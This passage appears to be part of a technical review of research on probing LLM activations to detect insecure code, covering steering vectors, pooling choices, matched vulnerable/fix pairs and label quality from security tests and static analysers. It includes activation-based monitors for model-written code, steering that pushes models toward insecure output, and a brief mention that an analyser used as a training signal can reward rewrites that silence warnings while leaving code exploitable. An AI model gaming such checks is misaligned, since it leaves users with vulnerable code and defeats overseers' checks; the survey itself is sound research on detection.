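To see whether the model separates the two kinds of answer, they look at the directions along which the activations vary most, called principal components. The first tracks the letter. Along the second, secure and insecure answers separate clearly at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that early and late layers contribute little. They show the separation in histograms but give no error rate.

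This is good evidence that the model represents which answer refers to the secure snippet, or to something associated with being secure. The prompt never mentions security, so v might represent the snippet that the model is more likely to choose for any reason, such as length or general correctness. The two snippets in the Java pairs differ by 159 characters on average. To check correctness, Wendlinger and colleagues compute a second direction from working and buggy code. Its cosine similarity with v, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one, is only 0.02 in Llama-3.1. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite it is 0.44, so the two directions overlap considerably in that model.

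The average over the first 50 pairs already has a similarity of about 0.99 with the average over the full set, so more pairs from the same source would change the direction little. This doesn't show that the direction represents vulnerability, because a direction for snippet length could converge just as fast. Changing the source has a larger effect than adding pairs. The researchers computed v from three different Python datasets, and at layer 15 the results had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder2 but only 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama-3.1. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have similarities close to 0, so even the Llama directions have a lot in common, but they aren't interchangeable.

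### Reading the direction inside code

The claim of awareness depends on taking v out of the forced choice and into running code. For each token i, Wendlinger and colleagues compute the similarity between v and the layer-15 activation a_i:

cos(v, a_i) = (v · a_i) / (|v| |a_i|).

They expect similarity to be high in secure code and negative at insecure tokens. Their example is a pair of Python functions that hash a password, one securely and one with MD5. They colour the three tokens with the highest similarity and the three with the lowest. The highest three are all in the secure function, while tokens in the MD5 version have strongly negative values.

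The paper and its appendices contain no per-token results beyond this example, so they don't show how often the pattern holds across programs or how often the lowest value falls on the vulnerable line. If the two functions were equally long and the values were independent, chance alone would put the top three tokens in the secure function and the bottom three in the other about once in 64 pairs. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, which makes such a pattern more likely. Because the researchers chose this example as an illustration, it can't show that the pattern occurs "often".

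The direction v also comes from "(A)", where the model has read two complete snippets and the letter stands for one of them. In the middle of a function, the model has seen only part of one version and has nothing to compare it with. If v represents the better of two options, it may have no clear meaning there. If v does respond to `md5`, it might do so in any program, because the name often appears near warnings about weak hashing. Ruling this out would require comparing the password example with a harmless use of MD5.

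Even the sign of the similarity is hard to interpret. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes whatever they share, but the activation at a code token still contains the shared part. In a toy case with v = (0, 1), if secure tokens have the activation (10, 3.5) and insecure tokens have (10, 2.5), their similarities to v are 0.33 and 0.24. Both are positive, although v separates the two groups perfectly. With a different shared part, both could be negative. A low value is therefore informative only when compared with the value for the matched secure version or for ordinary code tokens.

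Wendlinger and colleagues suggest a detector that raises an alarm when an activation points far enough in the insecure direction, but they leave it to future work. Their appendices test a classifier that sorts insecure snippets into four types of flaw, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72 at layer 14. The classifier reads the last token of a finished snippet, and all its examples are insecure, so the test doesn't show whether activations at the vulnerable line distinguish insecure code from secure code.

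### Steering with the direction

Wendlinger and colleagues test whether v affects what a model writes by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. They begin with the forced-choice prompts. At layers 13 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, adding v made the model pick the secure snippet more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The same changes in early or late layers had little effect. Pushing the model towards insecure code was easier than towards secure code.

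They then steer the models during code generation on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts with functional tests. They apply the vector at a single layer, to every token of the prompt and the answer. They measure security with two static analysers, which scan the source without running it. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Secure among working programs: v subtracted | No steering | v added | Working and secure: v subtracted | No steering | v added |
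|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral | 53.8 | 57.3 | 60.8 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 56.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| CodeLlama | 53.4 | 57.4 | 62.8 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

For the last four models, steering in either direction shifts security among working programs as expected, by 3.5 to 5.4 points. Steering also raised DeepSeek-Coder's share of working, secure programs from 16.8% to 20.1% on CWEval, which uses tests rather than static analysers to assess security. The share of working programs fell slightly. A general improvement in code quality would not easily explain both changes.

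Llama-3.1 is the weakest case, and it is also the model used for the layer-15 histogram and the MD5 example. Adding v raised the share of its working programs that were secure by 0.4 points, well within the 95% interval of ±1.5. Its joint score rose by 3.2 points, but the share of programs that worked also rose, from 75.9% to 78.8%. With five random vectors of the same length, 60.9% of working programs were secure, which is too close to 61.9% to tell apart. Stronger steering gives a clearer hint of an effect on security. Subtracting three times the vector lowered the secure share of working programs to 57.8%, although adding three times the vector also lowered it, to 59.9%.

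These experiments are better evidence about the model's choice at the `=` than about whether it notices a flaw it has written. In one example, the model completes the same unfinished web application with either a concatenated SQL query or a parameterised one, depending on the direction of steering. So v can influence which version a model writes. But that doesn't show that an unsteered model's activations shift along v once it has written the flaw, because a direction can control a choice without recording whether the choice was bad.

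### The model's own probabilities

The simplest alternative to a probe at the `=` is to compare the model's next-token probabilities for the insecure and secure continuations, which requires no training.

Melo, Reis and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, measure preferences of this kind on 2,516 pairs of vulnerable code and its fix from real projects. They score both versions with six base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and report a bias towards insecure code in about 92% of cases, but this figure includes every pair in which the vulnerable version does better on at least one of three measures. The results differ sharply between measures. The secure version has the higher total log-probability in only 15% to 16% of pairs, but it does better on perplexity, which averages over tokens, in 73% to 76%. It also does better in most pairs on the third measure, the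 model's average uncertainty about the next token.

Length could explain much of this disagreement. Fixes tend to add code, and the fixed snippets are 71 to 136 tokens longer on average, depending on the model's tokenizer. Each extra token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose a vulnerable snippet has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.6, and its fix has 171 tokens with an average of −1.5. The fix is more predictable per token, but its total is −256.5, compared with −160 for the vulnerable snippet. Averages can also favor the fix, because the added tokens may be routine code that is easy to predict.

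Melo and colleagues argue that length doesn't drive their result because, across pairs, the difference in length barely correlates with whether the model prefers the fix (−0.078 for CodeLlama-7B). But this test can easily miss an effect of length. If ten extra tokens are enough to make the model prefer the vulnerable version, another sixty can't change the outcome, so the correlation could be weak even if length determined the model's preference in nearly every pair.

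A pair of equal length is more informative. One fix to NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, moves a bounds check ahead of the code it protects. The published scores imply about 187 tokens for each version. DeepSeek-Coder gives the vulnerable order a total log-probability of −300.22 and the fixed order −305.13, which makes the vulnerable order about 135 times as probable. Length does not explain this preference for the insecure text, but it is only one example.

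Even a fair comparison of whole snippets wouldn't show what happens at the `=`. When a model always takes the most probable token, the choice between `'"` and `?"` depends on their probabilities at that one position, however improbable the rest of either version may be. Melo and colleagues keep the total because, they argue, it determines which version such a model writes, but this kind of decoding never compares totals. The scores in the paper cover the changed block and the lines around it, so they don't isolate the choice at the `=`.

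The right baseline for a probe at the `=` is the difference log p(`'"`) − log p(`?"`) at the same token. A thorough version would compare the total probability of all tokens that begin an insecure query with that of all tokens that begin a secure one. The comparison would also have to come earlier when the model builds the query with an f-string, Python's notation for inserting variables into text, because the decisive token is then the `f` before the opening quotation mark.

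Once the model has written the line, the same probabilities provide a different signal, which is how uncertain the model was. Rahman and colleagues ranked the statements of 4,091 insecure programs by how improbable their tokens were for the model that wrote them. The vulnerable statement ranked first in 5% of programs, compared with 9% for a random order. The AUC for telling vulnerable statements from others was 0.58. In one program, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passes a user's expression to `eval`, which runs whatever code the expression contains. The model was least certain seven lines earlier, at a list of forbidden strings.

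Models usually write vulnerable code with high confidence, and Rahman and colleagues prove that text written with near-certainty can add little to a prediction of security. The model's activations may still represent the flaw, because they can contain information that barely affects the next token. Uncertainty about the next token is therefore a weak baseline, and a probe at the vulnerable line should beat it easily.

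The same models do much better as reviewers. Rahman and colleagues showed a model its finished program twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once with an instruction to review its style. They measured how much less likely the model was to copy each statement under the security instruction. When statements were ranked by this drop, the vulnerable one came first in 51% of programs. In the `eval` example, the model under the security instruction gave a probability of 74% to `(ast`, the start of a call to a safer parser, and less than 1% to the token in the program. Under the style instruction, it gave the program's token 51%.

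Rahman and colleagues infer that the model has the relevant security knowledge but that this knowledge stays inactive during generation. Wendlinger and colleagues believe that models are often aware of the flaw as they write it. The review result fits both views, because the reviewer sees a complete program and is explicitly asked to look for vulnerabilities. To tell the views apart, researchers would need to read activations at the end of the vulnerable line, across many programs, while the model is writing code and has not been asked about security.

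## The case for reading after the whole snippet

Whether a line is safe can depend on the code that follows it. Suppose that `find_user` builds its query in one statement and runs it in another:

```python
        query = "SELECT id, name, email, role FROM users WHERE name = '" + username + "'"
        if not username.isalnum():
            raise ValueError("Invalid name")
        cur.execute(query)
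```

The first line is the same unsafe-looking concatenation as before, but the check rejects any name that contains a quotation mark or a space, so an attacker can't change the query. Without the check, the function is vulnerable. The causal mask makes the activations on the first line identical in both versions, so a probe that reads there must classify both the same way and get one wrong. A probe that reads at the end of the snippet can distinguish the two versions.

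The argument is even stronger for flaws that consist of missing code, such as an absent check or a file that is opened but never closed. The model may still add the missing code until it finishes the snippet, so we can only be certain of the flaw at the end.

Snippet labels also fit this position well. A security test or scanner checks the finished program, and an activation at the end of the snippet depends on exactly the text that was checked. An activation halfway through gets a label that partly depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet.

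Scoring each function once also gives a monitor only one chance per function to raise a false alarm, instead of one per line. The model that reads the code doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. Wiryadi proposes using an open-weight model to review code from commercial agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose users can't read the agents' activations.

The drawback is that the warning comes only after the code is written, although this can still be before anyone runs it. The researcher also has to turn hundreds of activations into one score.

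### Ways to pool

The simplest choice is to keep only the activation at the last token. This relies on attention to carry information about the flaw forward to that token.

The mean gives every token equal weight. A linear probe produces the same score whether the researcher averages the activations and then scores the result, or scores every token with w · h and averages the scores.

The result of taking the maximum depends on whether the tokens are scored first. Taking the highest token score keeps the token that looks most insecure. Taking the maximum of each of the 4,096 numbers separately before scoring produces a vector that may not resemble any token, since its first number could come from one line and its second from another. As a compromise, a sliding window averages over short runs of tokens, such as 16 at a time, and keeps the highest result, so a single noisy token has less influence.

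Learned pooling trains the weights together with the probe. In a common version, a trained vector q gives token i the weight

α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j),

and the probe reads the weighted sum of the activations. If q is zero, this is the mean. If q is large, nearly all the weight goes to one token. The extra parameters make learned pooling flexible, but they also make it easier to overfit a small dataset.

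### Five tokens among two hundred

A toy case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose each token in a 200-token function has a score with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The scores all centre on 0 if the function is secure, but five of them centre on 2 if it is insecure.

The mean for an insecure function is higher by 5 × 2 / 200 = 0.05 on average, and the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.071. The AUC is therefore Φ(0.05 / (0.071 × √2)) = Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The other methods compare as follows.

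| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 200 tokens | 0.69 |
| Maximum of all 200 tokens | 0.80 |
| Highest average among 20 blocks of ten, with all five shifted tokens in one block | 0.91 |
| One shifted token, if its position is known | 0.92 |
| Mean of the five shifted tokens, if their positions are known | 0.999 |

The maximum does worse than one well-chosen token because noise alone produces high scores. In a secure function, the highest of 200 scores is typically about 2.7, which is above the average score of a shifted token. The last row is the upper limit for learned pooling, which would reach it only if its weights picked out the flaw in every new function. Reading only the last token would give 0.5, unless that token was one of the five.

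Real tokens are correlated, which can help or hurt averaging. If the noise of any two tokens in a function has a correlation of just 0.05, averaging removes much less noise and the AUC of the mean falls from 0.69 to 0.56. But attention can spread the signal to later tokens. If the noise is independent and the flaw raises the scores of 100 later tokens by only 0.3 each, the AUC of the mean rises to 0.98. So we can't tell from the toy case which kind of pooling works best on real code.

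### Two samples from one prompt

Yan and Yao provide the best evidence that activations over a whole snippet distinguish between secure and insecure code written by the model itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Python tasks from four existing collections and sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. They labelled the answers with CodeQL, a static analyser that itself makes errors. The tasks cover five types of flaw, including path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, which puts an attacker's code in a web page.

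Their dataset has 9,342 pairs. The researchers train probes only on the 4,260 pairs in which both programs come from the same ordinary prompt. The other pairs combine a secure answer to the ordinary prompt with an insecure answer to a prompt that asks for something like skipping input validation. A probe trained on those could succeed by recognising the instruction.

For each type of flaw and each layer, the researchers average the activations over all response tokens and train a logistic regression on the averages. At the best layers, the classifiers reach 71% to 87% accuracy on held-out data. The best layer is between 9 and 11 of 32 for four flaws, and the last layer for improper certificate checks.

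Both programs in a pair share a prompt, so the signal that distinguishes them must come from the response, not from the prompt or the type of task. This does not show that the signal goes beyond what a classifier could learn from the text alone.

The 80/20 split could inflate the accuracy if it doesn't keep all answers to a prompt together. For example, five secure and five insecure answers to a prompt form 25 pairs, and each answer appears in five of them. If those pairs are divided between training and validation data, the same program can appear in both with the same label.

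### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Yan and Yao also check whether the attention heads with the best probe scores influence what the model writes. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. The researchers train a probe on every head's output, then test the 256 best-scoring heads for each flaw. They feed the model the secure and insecure programs by teacher forcing, set one head's output to zero at every response token, and measure how much the model's preference for the secure program changes.

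A head's probe rank barely predicts its effect. The rank correlation is at most 0.072 in absolute value for every flaw. The head with the largest effect has a probe rank between 64th and 249th of 256, depending on the flaw.

This is a useful warning, but the test leaves out the other 768 heads, and a correlation within the top quarter can be weak even if there is a clear relationship across all heads. For path traversal, no head reaches 65% accuracy, so the ranking may be mostly noise. The preference measure is the difference in average log-probability per token, so a head that matters only at the token where the programs diverge changes it very little.

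Steering gives some independent support for the distinction. Yan and Yao add the average difference between secure and insecure activations to selected heads while the model writes. On 51 cross-site scripting tasks, this lowers the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 17.6% when they choose heads by causal effect, but only to 52.9% when they choose them by probe accuracy. The two methods are closer for unsafe deserialisation, which lets an attacker run code by supplying a crafted data file. There the share falls from 64.7% to 19.6% with heads chosen by causal effect and to 23.5% with heads chosen by probe accuracy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the settings that worked best on the evaluation tasks.

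A successful snippet-level probe can make a good detector even if the model never uses the information the probe detects, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the code.

### Real vulnerabilities and their fixes

Wiryadi tests probes for reviewing human-written code, using five models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The training data consists of Python functions from before and after a security fix, covering path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. For each model, Wiryadi tries different layers, kinds of pooling and penalties on the weights, then keeps the combination with the best cross-validated AUC. Some form of max pooling was best for all five models, but Wiryadi reports only the winning setting for each, so the margin over the mean or the last token is unknown.

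On 152 held-out functions, the probes' AUC ranges from 0.77 to 0.85 across models. If half of those functions are vulnerable, an AUC near 0.80 has a 95% margin of about ±0.07, so the differences between models mean little. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes are right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% for the same models when asked directly whether a function is vulnerable.

The harder test uses 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from training, each fixed by changing a single function. The probes score the vulnerable version above the fixed version in 61% to 67% of cases. Wiryadi compares this result with the same models' answers to a yes-or-no question, scored by the probability of "yes".

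| Method | Vulnerable version ranked higher, range across models |
|---|---|
| Probe | 60.8–66.9% |
| Question without examples | 33.6–50.3% |
| Question with a few examples | 35.4–56.5% |
| Question with reasoning before the answer | 44.7–57.8% |

The probe beats every prompt on every model, but its lead over prompting with reasoning is statistically significant for only one of the five models. The written answers are much less useful than the probabilities, because the models give both versions of the code the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs.

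A whole-snippet probe can pick up information that is missing from the model's stated answer. But at 61% to 67% accuracy, it still gets about one pair in three wrong, and picking the worse of two versions is easier than judging whether a single function is safe.

### Ranking a pair and judging one snippet

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, measure both abilities on the same activations. They study eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on C code from three datasets of vulnerabilities and fixes, with 1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs. (Melo also led the study of whether models find vulnerable code more probable than its fix.)

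The ranking test subtracts the average secure activation from the average vulnerable activation in the training data to get a direction. A held-out pair counts as aligned if its vulnerable version lies further along this direction than its fix. In the main analysis, 87% to 88% of pairs are aligned across most layers, and averages for groups of similarly sized models range from 83% to 86%.

Judging single functions works far less well. The best AUC is 0.648, from a logistic regression on activations averaged over tokens, and a small neural network does no better. The same kind of probe is better at telling types of vulnerability apart, with a median AUC of 0.877, but there it can rely on what the code is about, since buffer handling looks quite different from a database query.

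Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is easier to detect as a relation between two programs than as a property of one. But the model processes each program separately, so its activations for one contain no information about the other. The researchers introduce the comparison when they subtract one program's activations from the other's. A simpler description is that vulnerability slightly shifts activations that already vary a great deal from function to function.

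A small calculation shows that this is enough to explain the gap. Suppose that a fix lowers a function's score by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across pairs. The vulnerable version then scores higher in Φ(1/0.9), or 87%, of pairs. Now suppose that the functions also differ in their baseline scores, with a standard deviation of 1.75. For a vulnerable function and an unrelated secure one, the AUC is

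Φ(1 / √(2 × 1.75² + 0.9²)) ≈ 0.65.

Both versions in a pair have the same baseline, so it cancels out when they are compared, but the difference in baseline between unrelated functions is large enough to hide the effect of the fix. The numbers are illustrative because the ranking test and the single-function probe use different directions, but ordinary variation between programs would be enough to produce them.

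Ranking is still useful when there are two versions to compare. Melo and colleagues point to code review, where every proposed change comes with a before and an after. A monitor for generated code has a harder problem, because a function written from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with. The monitor could sample a second answer to the same prompt, but ranking the two would show only which looks riskier, and both might be vulnerable.

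### When length or an edit passes for a flaw

Subtracting two versions of a function removes what they share but leaves any systematic difference between originals and fixes, most obviously length. In the dataset that Melo and colleagues analyse most closely, vulnerable code is 20% longer on average. A direction that tracked only length could rank many pairs correctly but would do badly on single functions, because their lengths vary by much more than 20%. The researchers attribute this same pattern to vulnerability.

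They check whether length explains the signal by removing the part of each activation that length predicts, and report that the signal survives. Their supporting figures are for single functions, where the best AUC stays between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models. This is good evidence that length doesn't drive the 0.648, but it doesn't show how much of the 87% would remain after the same correction. A simple baseline would be the share of pairs that length alone ranks correctly.

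Averaging can also make the result depend on function length in a less obvious way. In many language models, the activation at the first token is far larger than the others and keeps almost the same direction through the middle layers. A mean over T tokens gives it a weight of 1/T, so it contributes less in longer functions. This would produce a direction that barely changes between layers. Melo and colleagues find such a direction. Its cosine similarity is about 0.99 between any two of the layers they compare from 3 to 23, then drops to around zero at layer 27, the last. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by leaving the first token out of the average.

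Length also distorts the maximum, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. If two secure functions have 1,000 and 200 tokens, and their scores contain only independent noise as in the toy case, the highest of all 1,200 scores is equally likely to fall on any token. The longer function therefore has the higher maximum 83% of the time (1,000/1,200).

A direction may also capture editing in general. Fixes tend to add checks and error handling, and developers often tidy the surrounding code at the same time. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may reflect such changes. They find that a direction computed from one family of flaws correctly ranks 83.9% of pairs from other families on average, but we would expect this whether the direction represents vulnerability in general or unedited code in general. Testing it on ordinary edits with no security purpose would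 distinguish these explanations. If the direction ranked the old version above the new one just as often for those edits, it would have little to do with security. The researchers say that such data is scarce, and the closest dataset they cite has 16 examples of restructured C++ code.

Wiryadi's results leave the same question open. For three of the five models, the probe's success rate differs by less than 3 points between familiar and unfamiliar types of flaw, and Wiryadi reports no control for length or for edits in general. The pairs from Yan and Yao avoid the editing problem because each program is a fresh sample rather than a revision of the other, but the two programs can still differ in length.

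### Keeping pairs together

Matched pairs also make it easy to split data badly. Suppose the secure version of `find_user` is in the training data and the insecure version is in the test data. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise features of this function that have nothing to do with security, such as its variable names, and associate them with the label "secure". When the probe is tested on the insecure version, which is almost identical, those features push its score towards "secure".

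Leaked near-copies lower the score here, although they usually inflate it. Melo and colleagues keep both versions in the same cross-validation fold, and report that this raises the AUC by 0.055 for the last token and 0.016 for the mean. The mean may be less sensitive to this choice because it blurs some of the details that a probe could memorise.

Pooling matters more, contributing 0.117. If that is the gap between mean pooling, with the best AUC of 0.648, and the last token, then the last token scored only about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A researcher who used the last token and split pairs at random could easily conclude that the models hold no information about vulnerability.

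Keeping pairs together isn't always enough. Wiryadi groups whole projects, and with several samples per prompt, the natural unit is the prompt.

### The argument for the last token

By contrast, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* against averaging activations across tokens, because only the last token can draw on the whole program and averaging would smooth away the sharp signal of a flaw. They also argue that this signal is weak compared with the rest of the activation. In deep layers, the difference between the average vulnerable and average secure activations is less than 5% as large as the overall average activation.

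The 5% figure is less of a problem than it sounds, because the overall average is the same for every program and a linear probe can cancel it with its constant *b*. Classification is hard because programs vary along the direction that separates the classes. Shan and colleagues also measure this and find that separation peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the end of the network. This is a good reason not to read the final layer, whichever tokens a researcher uses.

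SAGE feeds the last token's activation into a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Shan and colleagues train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations and classify programs at the same time. They then replace the last token's activation with the mean or maximum across all tokens. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions) as a range across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

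| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul (C/C++) | 0.72–0.79 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.34–0.54 |
| PrimeVul (C/C++) | 0.21–0.24 | 0.17–0.22 | 0.16–0.18 |
| PreciseBugs (13 languages) | 0.10–0.12 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.00–0.01 |

The last token performs best for every model on every dataset. But the comparison appears to use only the sparse classifier, so it doesn't show that the last token would also be best for an ordinary linear probe. An ordinary linear probe scored between 0.36 and 0.42 on BigVul and slightly below zero on PreciseBugs.

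SAGE's large drop in performance from BigVul to PrimeVul is also a concern. With CodeLlama, it catches 78% of vulnerable functions in BigVul and wrongly flags about 1% of secure ones. In PrimeVul it catches 32% and wrongly flags about 3%. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which by itself lowers the coefficient, but their rarity can't explain why the detector misses a much larger share of them. Part of what it learns from BigVul is probably specific to that dataset.

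The last token can attend to the whole program, but its activation may not retain the information that matters for security. The model uses that activation to help predict what comes next. After a function's final bracket, that might be a blank line or the start of another function, and neither depends much on whether a query was safe. A mean over all tokens includes the last token's activation as well as those close to the flaw.

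### Learning where to read

A researcher can also learn from data which activations to use. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, introduce AutoProbe, which learns how much weight to give different tokens and layers. It considers only the first and last tokens of the whole response and of the code within it, and reads layers at regular intervals at each of these four positions. A trained score determines the weight of each activation, and a small neural network classifies the combined result.

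The researchers generated ten answers per task with six models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and counted a program as secure if two static analysers found no problems in it. They trained on some benchmarks and tested on others. AutoProbe's accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 for a probe that reads the last token at the last layer. Classifiers given only the code's text scored 0.75 to 0.86, so the last-token probe had no clear advantage over them.

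Most of AutoProbe's gain may come from avoiding a bad layer. Vu and colleagues also searched for the single best combination of position and layer for each model. These combinations reached 0.84 to 0.94 and beat AutoProbe for five of the six models. A researcher wouldn't know the best combination in advance, but the result suggests that one well-chosen activation can be enough.

These accuracies don't show how well AutoProbe separates two answers to the same prompt, because it may partly be detecting risky tasks. For CodeLlama-7B, labelling every program secure would be right about 73% of the time.

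The four positions also leave out the inside of the program, where the flaw is. Performance fell when the researchers used every token, but they ran that test on whether programs work, with one model and one benchmark. In the same setting, taking the maximum of the weighted activations gave an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the mean. It would be risky to assume that either result carries over to security.

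Vu and colleagues also show that "the last token" needs a precise definition, because models often explain their code after writing it. In one example, three models wrote nearly the same faulty function, but the final token of the response was "correctly" for one and "False" for the other two. A probe on this token classified the first program correctly and the other two incorrectly. To probe the code itself, researchers should read activations at the last token of the code, or run the code through the model again without the explanation.

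### Why the studies disagree

The five studies differ in so many ways that their scores can't settle which pooling is best.

| Study | Code | Secure examples | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Yao | Python, written by the model | Other answers to the same prompt | Mean, with no comparison |
| Wiryadi | Python, written by people | Fixes | Maximum beats mean and last token |
| Melo and colleagues | C, written by people | Fixes | Choice of pooling adds 0.117 to the AUC, and the mean gives the best result |
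| Shan and colleagues | Mostly C/C++, written by people | Mostly unrelated functions | Last token beats mean and maximum |
| Vu and colleagues | Python, written by the model | Answers to many prompts | Learned weights beat the last token at the last layer |

The types of flaw probably explain some of the disagreement. Wiryadi's four training flaws all involve untrusted input, and the dangerous expression is often a few distinctive tokens, which suits taking the maximum over tokens. Many C vulnerabilities depend on whether a length matches the size of a buffer declared elsewhere, so no single token looks wrong. In Wiryadi's preliminary tests, detection was at chance for flaws found mainly in C and C++, although the cause could also be the language or a shortage of examples.

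The mean also does worse on longer code. In the toy case, its AUC for a function of T tokens is Φ(10/√(2T)), which falls from 0.69 at 200 tokens to 0.63 at 471, the average length in BigVul. PreciseBugs contains whole files, which Shan and colleagues cut down to windows of 4,096 tokens around the known bug. The formula gives 0.54 at that length, so the mean's poor performance there is unsurprising. A detector in real use also wouldn't know where to centre the window.

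The choice of secure examples may matter most. Secure functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 17 to 1 in the BigVul test set and 44 to 1 in PrimeVul's, so most secure functions can't be the fix of a vulnerable one. A detector can then gain from recognising what kind of function tends to be vulnerable, which the last token may summarise well. In matched pairs of a vulnerable function and its fix, both are the same kind of function, so only the details of the flaw can help. A probe could therefore do best with the last token on test sets like BigVul's and PrimeVul's and with the mean or the maximum on matched pairs, even if the model processed the code in the same way.

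## The case for one label per snippet

A function that stores passwords should hash them with a salt, a random value that makes equal passwords produce different hashes. A model that writes `sha256(pw)` omits the salt, yet the program runs and passes an ordinary unit test. No single token is at fault, since SHA-256 is a sound choice for many other jobs. Rahman and colleagues test for this kind of flaw by checking that two hashes of the same password differ. Any correct method passes, so the label doesn't depend on one specific repair.

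The best argument for giving each snippet one label is that attackers exploit what a program does, and running a test or an exploit checks that behavior directly. To label individual lines, someone must also decide where the fault lies. If a password hash lacks a salt, for example, the salt could be added in several places.

Snippet labels also take little work once a test exists, because one test can label every program that any model writes for the task. Rahman and colleagues labelled 64,137 programs with tests for 899 tasks, about 71 programs per task. They labelled lines in generated code only where a static analyser flagged a statement in a program that had also failed its security test, and most insecure programs have no flagged statement.

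### Security tests

Peng, Cui and colleagues considered earlier evaluations seriously inaccurate, so in *CWEval* (2025) they built the benchmark that Sternfeld and colleagues later used. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a program fails the benchmark's security test only if it behaves insecurely when attacked. A query that appends a harmless constant would therefore pass, even if it resembles vulnerable code.

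When tests are wrong, they usually miss a flaw, because they include only the attacks their author thought of. Suppose `find_user` deletes the capitalised word `OR` from the name before building the query. It would withstand `' OR '1'='1` but fail against the same attack in lower case. Tests can also be too strict, for example when they enforce a limit the prompt doesn't mention. And they usually cover one type of flaw, so "secure" means only that the program resisted that type of attack.

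Tests take a lot of work to write, because the writer must already know the vulnerability. Two widely used sets of security prompts, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, have no executable tests. Rahman and colleagues assembled 899 tasks, 819 of which come from a single Python benchmark.

### Static analysers

Static analysers are the easiest source of labels because they don't require a test for each task. Rahman and colleagues ran four of them (Bandit, Semgrep, cppcheck and Flawfinder) and counted only findings that matched the flaw the task was about. The analysers produced a matching finding for 15% of the working but insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones.

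Such a finding is almost worthless as a label. Overall, 37% of the working programs were insecure. Among those with a finding, the share would be

0.15 × 0.37 / (0.15 × 0.37 + 0.12 × 0.63) ≈ 0.42.

Used as a detector, an analyser finding has an AUC of (1 + 0.15 − 0.12) / 2, or about 0.52. Some of the 12% may be real flaws that the security tests missed, but the analysers still left 85% of insecure programs unflagged.

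CodeQL, which Yan and Yao used for their labels, might do better because it traces how data moves through a program. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers found the target flaw in 39% of the programs.

| Analyser | Share of vulnerable programs it flags | Share of flagged programs that are vulnerable |
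|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both agree | 30% | 76% |

Totals can hide these errors. Semgrep labeled 60% of the programs secure, and the reviewers labeled 61% secure, but the totals were close only because Semgrep's misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out.

These error rates mean that about a third of the programs CodeQL flags are secure and about a third of those it passes are vulnerable. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, a probe that classified every program correctly would agree with CodeQL only about 67% of the time. Yan and Yao report agreement of 71% to 87%. If CodeQL made as many errors on their programs, their probes must have learned some of those errors too. CodeQL may well have made fewer, since they chose five types of flaw for which it has validated queries. They acknowledge that CodeQL misses an unknown number of flaws, and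 describe their results as rates of *detectable* vulnerability.

A clean report doesn't prove that code is secure either. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) examined 654 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep found anything. A language model flagged possible flaws in 235 of them, and attempts to exploit those flaws succeeded at least partly in 95, or 14.5% of the 654 files. The files come from security benchmarks and a set of deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate for ordinary generated code could be quite different. The flaws that both analysers missed included weak random number generators and password hashes that are too fast to compute. Both are among the weak defaults that were also hard to predict with prompt-end probes.

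*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that pattern rules also can't detect a missing authorisation check. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that an analyser used as a training signal can reward superficial rewrites that silence a warning but leave the code exploitable.

### Fixes from real projects

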